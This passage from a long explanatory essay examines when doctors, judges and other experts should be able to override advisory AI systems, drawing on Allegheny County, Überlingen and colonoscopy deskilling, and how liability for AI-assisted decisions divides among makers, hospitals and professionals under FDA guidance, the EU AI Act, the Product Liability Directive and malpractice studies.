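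By November, Whyte was urging hospitals to judge AI by patients' outcomes instead of its cost, in an interview in Southwick's *What the AMA CEO Said About AI at the HLTH USA Conference* (2026). Researchers could test the essay's claim by randomly assigning patients to an AI that acts alone or to one whose advice a doctor can override, and comparing their outcomes. According to Medical Economics, legal, regulatory and payment barriers limit such trials.

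### Facts the system cannot see

Meehl himself gave the classic argument for allowing overrides. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg, nobody should stick with the formula. The formula was sound, but its inputs didn't include the broken leg. For the antibiotic adviser, the equivalent is a patient who mentions a reaction to drug A that another hospital never recorded.

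A broken leg is a good reason to override the system because it is easy to verify and almost certain to change the outcome. A judge's impression that a defendant is sorry has neither quality. If experts treat every such impression as an equally good reason to override, they will find too many exceptions, as Dawes and his colleagues described.

Some systems lack important facts by design. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment with a tool that predicts whether a child will enter foster care. The tool couldn't use the text of the caller's report because the agency didn't upload it to state servers. Social workers read the whole report aloud, then looked at the score and discussed the case until they all agreed on what to do. Reading the report first made sense because it contained information that the tool didn't use.

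Allegheny County in Pennsylvania accidentally tested whether workers can resist a faulty score. In August 2016, it introduced a tool to help hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool turned county records into a score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's predicted risk of removal from the home was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. The county later found that some database searches had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had sometimes shown workers incorrect scores.

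*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores from the correct data and compared them with the scores the workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They could notice a problem because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* identifies this access to the records as an important part of the design.

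This evidence from real decisions is encouraging but limited. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the study compared workers' decisions with the model's own corrected score, not with what later happened to the child. It therefore shows that workers moved towards what a working tool would have recommended, but not that they protected more children. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that the tool did not significantly reduce or increase existing disparities. Other research on the same tool, cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), found that workers' overrides reduced racial bias in its recommendations, the opposite of what happened in Kentucky.

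### Errors that every user shares

A mistake in a widely used system can harm far more patients than one doctor's mistaken belief. Suppose a system recommends doses for 100,000 patients a year across 200 hospitals, and an error in one rule makes the dose too low for the 1% of patients who are on dialysis. If doctors can't override the system, 1,000 patients a year get the wrong dose. If doctors can override it and they correct the dose in a fifth of these cases, 200 of those patients get the right one.

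Those 200 corrections raise overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so a few hundred bad overrides elsewhere could cancel them out. They are more valuable as a warning, because the system's maker would see 200 objections concentrated in one kind of patient and could correct the rule for all 1,000. A ban on overrides would otherwise remove this warning, so a system that experts can't overrule still needs a button for recording objections and somebody to read them.

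### Deciding in advance which instruction prevails

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals between aircraft to coordinate opposite manoeuvres. TCAS told the cargo plane to descend and the passenger jet to climb. But an air traffic controller in Zurich, who couldn't see these instructions, had just told the passenger jet to descend. Its crew obeyed the controller, the cargo crew obeyed TCAS, and both aircraft descended until they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

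If both crews had followed TCAS, or if the controller had known its instructions to them, the aircraft would probably have missed each other. The German investigators found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization then made explicit in its procedures that a pilot must follow a TCAS instruction even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

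This rule suits the task for reasons that don't apply everywhere. The crews have only seconds to act, the two aircraft have to do opposite things, and the controller's information is less current than the system's. A doctor choosing an antibiotic usually has time to question the patient, and the choice doesn't have to match what another doctor is doing at that moment. Überlingen is therefore a poor argument for letting software win every dispute. It is a good argument for telling everyone beforehand who wins which disputes. A hospital could set rules like these for the antibiotic adviser:

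| The doctor wants to | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse A because the patient reports an allergy | The doctor prevails at once | Delay is dangerous and the adviser may lack this fact |
| Give A despite a recorded allergy | A second doctor must agree | A wrong override could kill |
| Give C instead of B because of a fact missing from the record | The doctor prevails and records the fact | The next doctor and the maker both need it |
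| Give C instead of B on a hunch | The doctor prevails, and a reviewer later checks the result | The hunch may be right, but the hospital should find out |

A stricter hospital might ban overrides that the expert can't explain. The ban would prevent many bad overrides, but it would also stop experts like the neonatal nurses who detected infections before they could explain how from overruling the system.

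The results of past overrides can show whether the rules on overriding should be looser or tighter. A record of 60 right overrides and 30 wrong ones is unlikely to be luck, but 6 right and 3 wrong could easily be, since nine tosses of a fair coin give at least six heads about a quarter of the time. Most doctors will override too rarely for the hospital to judge them individually, so it would have to pool their results by type of override. It would also need laboratory results for a fair sample of the overridden cases, including those in which the patient recovered.

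### How loss of skill weakens the expert as a check

An expert who accepts a system's advice for years gets less practice at deciding alone. Suppose the doctor who made 60 right overrides and 30 wrong ones slowly loses the ability to tell good advice from bad, and ends up with 40 right and 50 wrong. Final accuracy falls from 88% to 84%, which is below the adviser's own accuracy. The doctor might also stop objecting at all, and the hospital could mistake the drop in overrides for a sign that the adviser had improved.

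The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

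The fall is too large to be easily explained by chance, but the study was observational and can't show that the AI caused it. The study compared two periods, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between them. It also had no comparison group of doctors who had never used the AI, whose results over the same months would have revealed such a change. A randomised study would give the AI to some doctors and not others, and test both groups without it at intervals.

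Later evidence hasn't clearly settled the matter. When Medical Economics reported the JAMA essay's warning about deskilling a year later, it still used the example of doctors who had used AI in colonoscopy. A few months of one procedure is weak evidence for predictions about lawyers or engineers, although any skill may plausibly fade without practice.

The JAMA essay treats doctors' fading skills as another reason to expect AI alone to pull ahead. But a hospital that let those skills lapse would have trouble coping when the system failed, or noticing that a new version had started to miss allergies. Aviation faced this problem earlier. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constantly using automation could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft from trouble.

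A hospital could do something similar by hiding the advice in 1 case in 20 until the doctor has chosen a drug. If the doctor can still revise the choice, patients lose little, and the first choices show whether unaided skill is declining. This is harder to do in colonoscopy, because a doctor who misses a growth can't easily go back for it the next day. Practice on recorded examinations would be safer, though it tests only whether the doctor can recognise a growth on a screen, not how well they steer the camera to it.

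## Who answers for a decision made on the system's advice?

A doctor whose unaided skill has faded still signs the prescription. If the treatment harms the patient, an inquiry has to settle three questions, and with advisory software the answers can be different people. The first is who is *legally liable*, meaning whom a court can order to pay compensation. The second is who is *professionally responsible*, meaning who must justify the decision to the patient, the employer and the licensing body. The third is who was *able to prevent* the error, meaning who had the right information, enough time and the authority to act.

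### One prescription, four people

Suppose the antibiotic adviser contributes to four harmful prescriptions at the same hospital.

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| A guideline halved the dose of B a year ago, but the rule still gives the old dose | The author of the rules |
| The model estimates a 6% chance of resistance when the true chance is 25%, because its maker tested it at only one hospital | The model's maker |
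| Staff found the warning about blank allergy fields annoying, so the hospital switched it off | The hospital |
| The patient could have named the allergy, but the doctor didn't ask | The doctor |

The doctor signed all four prescriptions and is professionally responsible for each. But in the second case, the doctor had no practical way of knowing that the 6% figure was wrong.

Legal liability can also differ from what the right-hand column shows. The author of the rules probably works for a company, so a claim would go to the company. A court would usually find the doctor negligent only if a reasonably careful doctor would have acted differently, and few doctors would have questioned the 6%. If the patient can't prove a case against the maker or the hospital, the patient bears the loss.

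### Software that the FDA leaves doctors to check

In the United States, the government's role in checking an advisory system can depend on whether a doctor is able to check it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, so its makers don't need the FDA's permission to sell it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's nonbinding interpretation of that law. The FDA issued this version on 6 January 2026 and slightly corrected it on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript of the corrected text.

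Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
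4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA reads the third criterion as covering software that offers options, such as a list of treatments. Software that gives one specific answer doesn't meet it. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples, similar to the antibiotic adviser, is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

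This is a choice about enforcement, and Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* warns that the FDA could change its mind. National Law Review says that the FDA doesn't explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. If the chance of resistance were 6% for B and 8% for C, both drugs would pass the 10% limit, but the adviser would still name only B. A cautious maker would show both in order, since a prioritised list can meet the third criterion.

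Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The single-option policy can cover a program that predicts the risk of future heart problems, but not one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. The FDA also classes software as a device if it detects sepsis and raises an alarm, which is what the Epic model does. A program that gives advice on patients in septic shock would presumably be a device too, but the same program might not be regulated if its maker offered it only for mild infections.

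The 29 January text of the FDA's guidance defines automation bias under the fourth criterion and adds that urgency increases it. Some summaries are misleading on this point. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* describes the FDA as having removed its discussion of automation bias and urgency, while Greenberg Traurig more accurately describes a move from the third criterion to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the guidance isn't a fundamental deregulatory shift, although FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented it as cutting unnecessary regulation.

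### Will the doctor review the basis?

The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language what inputs the software uses, how it works, what data it relies on and how well it did in validation. The software should also flag any values missing for the patient. In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites still counts as a device, partly because the doctor can't see which variables influenced its recommendation.

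A good explanation helps only if doctors read it. In the research on cited sources described earlier, people opened a language model's sources only 22–28% of the time. If doctors review the basis for a quarter of recommendations and recognise half of the faults there, they will catch one wrong recommendation in eight.

Doctors' accounts of how carefully they check are weak evidence of how carefully they do. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, only 6.2% agreed that they looked less thoroughly at a scan after the AI had marked it negative. But when readers in the Nottingham mammography study used AI, they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed than they did when reading without it. These were different people doing a different task, so the results don't contradict each other. People may also not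 notice when they are checking less carefully.

Some advice is hard to check, even for a doctor who reads everything. For example, the doctor couldn't tell from the maker's account of how it tested the resistance model that the 6% estimate is wrong for patients at this hospital.

The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to learn whether they meet the criterion. A useful test would plant faults that doctors could find by reading the basis for the system's advice, then count how many they catch under normal time pressure. If doctors catch few, it would be hard to argue that their review can replace the regulator's.

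### Oversight and liability in the European Union

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, which include many medical devices and tools that help judges apply the law. This oversight doesn't exempt a system from regulation. Makers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

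The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as assisting courts, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover. In the Act's 2024 text, those products include medical devices. Article 14 has the same weakness as the FDA's fourth criterion. It requires makers to enable oversight, but a system can meet that requirement even if its users miss most of its errors.

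The rules on compensation change sooner. EU countries must put the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market from that date. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless.

In the summer of 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany, one of the twelve, published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Several of the others seem likely to miss the deadline.

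Product liability traditionally depended on whether a product was defective when it left the factory, a test that fits poorly with software that changes after sale. The Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) explains that the German law will also take into account the control that makers keep through updates. Mondaq's *Neues Produkthaftungssystem* reports that the draft listed a product's ability to learn among the factors for judging a defect. Parliament later amended only the provision on disclosing evidence, so this factor should still be in the act.

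Retraining a model can also shift liability from the maker to the hospital. Under the German law, anyone who substantially changes a product can become liable as its manufacturer, and Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI on one's own data could count. A hospital that refits the adviser's resistance model to its own cultures might then take over the maker's liability. It could avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in a part it hadn't changed, such as a dosing rule. Courts will have to decide whether routine refitting is a substantial change, and the uncertainty could discourage hospitals from making the local adjustments that learned models often need. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* adds that a substantial change or update may bring a product sold before December 2026 under the new rules.

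Whether the maker is liable will sometimes depend on the country. The directive lets makers defend themselves by proving that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, but countries may remove this defence. Finland will continue to exclude it and Germany will mostly keep it, so the maker of a learned model with an undiscoverable flaw might be liable in Finland but not in Germany.

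Liability also depends on the field, because the directive mainly covers injury and damage to private property. It would apply if the wrong crack limit caused a crash that injured passengers. A client who loses money because a legal tool invented a case would probably have to sue the lawyer instead.

### When can a patient sue the doctor?

In a malpractice case, the court asks whether the doctor met the *standard of care*, which is roughly what a reasonably careful doctor would have done. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this test to AI advice. It covers eight cases, which differ in whether the advice is right or wrong, whether it recommends standard or unusual care, and whether the doctor follows or rejects it. In four of them the patient gets the right treatment, so there is no injury to sue over.

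The table shows the other four and the results of two experiments. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher score is better for the doctor.

| What the doctor did before the patient came to harm | Liable, on the 2019 analysis | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice to give standard care | No | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
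| Followed wrong advice to give unusual care | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Rejected right advice to give unusual care | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Rejected right advice to give standard care | Yes | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

According to the 2019 analysis, a doctor who always gives standard care is safe from liability whatever the AI recommends. Ridley, in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, quotes the conclusion that the safest use of AI is "as a confirmatory tool". The drawback, according to Price and colleagues, is that an AI that improves on current practice will sometimes recommend unusual care, and doctors who fear a lawsuit may reject it.

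Experiments suggest that ordinary people see it differently. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, five times as much. Participants judged doctors who followed the unusual advice slightly more favourably than those who rejected it and gave the standard dose, even though the unusual dose had harmed the patient.

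Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They added 248 German doctors because German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case. This time, US participants rated following and rejecting unusual advice about equally, but still gave the lowest rating to a doctor who rejected advice to give standard care. (The paper prints one German average as 60.07 on the seven-point scale, but its other figures imply 6.07.)

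Tacconelli and colleagues present this as confirmation of the earlier result, and the order of the four US ratings is the same. But the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. The two US samples came from different survey companies, so the drop may not reflect a change in public opinion. Either way, the 2020 figures probably shouldn't be used to predict how a jury would react now.

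The participants gave these ratings without hearing opposing experts or discussing the case with other jurors, so the ratings may not match real verdicts. Both experiments also used the same story. Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, and a US judge can dismiss a case if the doctor clearly followed standard care. The doctor who rejected unusual advice may therefore be safer in practice than the ratings suggest.

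Lawsuits are also a poor way to learn whether overrides help, because successful overrides almost never reach court. A patient may sue when a doctor rejects good advice, but nobody sues when a doctor rejects bad advice and the patient recovers.

### How jurors judge a missed finding

In another experiment, from 2025, members of the public acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided against the radiologist.

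| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged a radiologist more harshly for missing a brain bleed that an AI had flagged than for missing the same bleed without AI. Telling jurors that half of the AI's alarms were false removed this difference for the brain bleed, but most of it remained when the radiologist missed a cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes the lead author, Michael Bernstein, who thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right.

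Error rates can mislead jurors as well as inform them. If only 1% of an AI's negative results are wrong, a juror may conclude that the AI is excellent and that the bleed must have been hard to see. But if 1% of all scans show a bleed, a program that never raised an alarm would have the same error rate. Jurors therefore also need to know how common bleeds are.

The radiologist's routine also affects how people judge liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had rejected a correct AI alarm. Nearly 75% sided against the radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the alarm, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The radiologist missed the bleed in both scenarios, so the patient fared no better,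 but the extra reading probably looked like extra care. Nobody yet knows whether reading twice would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses something (AJMC, 2026).

One of the researchers, Grayson Baird, thinks liability discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI. In the survey of 65 radiologists, 32.3% worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm to avoid a lawsuit may send the patient for needless tests, and an inquiry into missed bleeds would not account for that harm.

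### Judges and lawyers

The best-known court case about risk scores in sentencing is State v. Loomis, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence from a judge who had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The company that made COMPAS kept its method secret, so Loomis couldn't check how the program had weighed the facts about him. The court upheld the sentence and ruled that judges may consider such a score as long as it doesn't determine the sentence. It also required that judges receive written warnings about the scores' limits, including a warning that some studies had raised doubts about how the scores classify minority offenders.

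The court in Loomis left the judge responsible for the sentence but gave the judge little means of checking the score. A warning that a score may be biased doesn't tell a judge how far to discount it for a particular defendant. US judges are also immune from lawsuits over their rulings. A defendant who gets too long a sentence can appeal but can't sue the judge for damages, so possibly nobody is legally liable even though the judge is professionally responsible.

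In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry, whatever software helped write it. In Mata v. Avianca (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited fake cases generated by ChatGPT.

Later penalties have been harsher. In Lacey v. State Farm (2025), two law firms had to pay about $31,100 after one lawyer sent colleagues an AI-assisted outline containing false citations, and they put the citations in a brief without checking them. In Johnson v. Dunn (2025), an Alabama federal judge decided that fines weren't deterring lawyers. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case, although only one had added the false citations.

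The suppliers of the AI tools paid nothing in these cases. This is easier to justify for citations than for most kinds of advice, because a lawyer can find out in minutes whether a case exists. The person who signed could therefore have prevented the error.

### Does the nearest person absorb the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its maker.

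One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched off. The pilots then stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish pointed out that automation had also left pilots with less practice at flying by hand.

One could reply that professionals knowingly accept this responsibility. Doctors and pilots have authority, pay and status partly because they answer for the result, and many carry insurance against mistakes. Patients also benefit from having one identifiable person who must explain what happened. If a doctor could always blame the software, nobody treating the patient would have much reason to question it.

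This reply is convincing for a lawyer who didn't look up a citation or a doctor who didn't ask about allergies. It is much weaker for the 6% estimate, because accepting responsibility for a decision doesn't give anyone the information needed to get it right. Doctors also can't knowingly accept a risk if nobody has told them how often the system is wrong at their hospital.

Professionals disagree about how much of the responsibility is theirs. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected radiologists to take legal responsibility for harm from AI, while another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

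A fair division would make each party responsible for what it could realistically have checked. The maker would answer for the rules, the model and its claims about them. The hospital would answer for local testing, settings and how much time doctors get to review advice. The doctor would answer for facts available at the bedside. In practice, the doctor's name is on every prescription, while evidence about the maker and the hospital is often in company files.

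### Records that an inquiry would need

To divide responsibility this way, an inquiry has to reconstruct what each party knew and did.

| Record | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| The inputs as the system received them, with blanks marked | Whether the fault began in the patient's record or in the software |
| The version of the rules and model, and who last changed each setting | Whether the maker or the hospital introduced the fault |
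| Everything the screen showed, including stated confidence | Whether the doctor had a fair chance to notice |
| The doctor's first choice, final choice and reason for any override | Whether the advice changed the decision |
| How long the doctor had, and whether they opened the basis for the advice | Whether an independent review was possible and took place |
| Test results, earlier complaints and notices of known faults | Whether the maker or hospital already knew of the problem |

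For the patient whose infection resisted B, these records might show that the hospital used the model as the maker supplied it, without testing it locally, and that the screen gave no warning. The maker and the hospital would then bear most of the responsibility. If the screen had displayed "not tested at this hospital" and the doctor had dismissed the message in two seconds, the doctor would bear more of it. But if the hospital allowed only two minutes per patient, the same log would also be evidence against the hospital.

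Patients can rarely get the maker's records without a court's help. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act* reports that German courts will be able to order makers to disclose technical documentation, test material and monitoring data. If a maker refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective, according to A&O Shearman. The final act also lets courts order disclosure from third parties, which could include the supplier of a language model. But third parties can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and their refusal doesn't lead the court to presume a defect.

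The records also have to be kept long enough to be used in a lawsuit. The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but patients often have years to sue. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months might have only the signed prescription as evidence, which would make the doctor look responsible.

A permanent record can also distort an inquiry. Some hospitals save the AI's marks on the image, so a lawyer can later show a jury the exact spot the radiologist dismissed. A hospital that keeps such marks should also record the AI's false-alarm rate at the time, since jurors in the brain bleed experiment judged the same decision much less harshly when they knew that rate.
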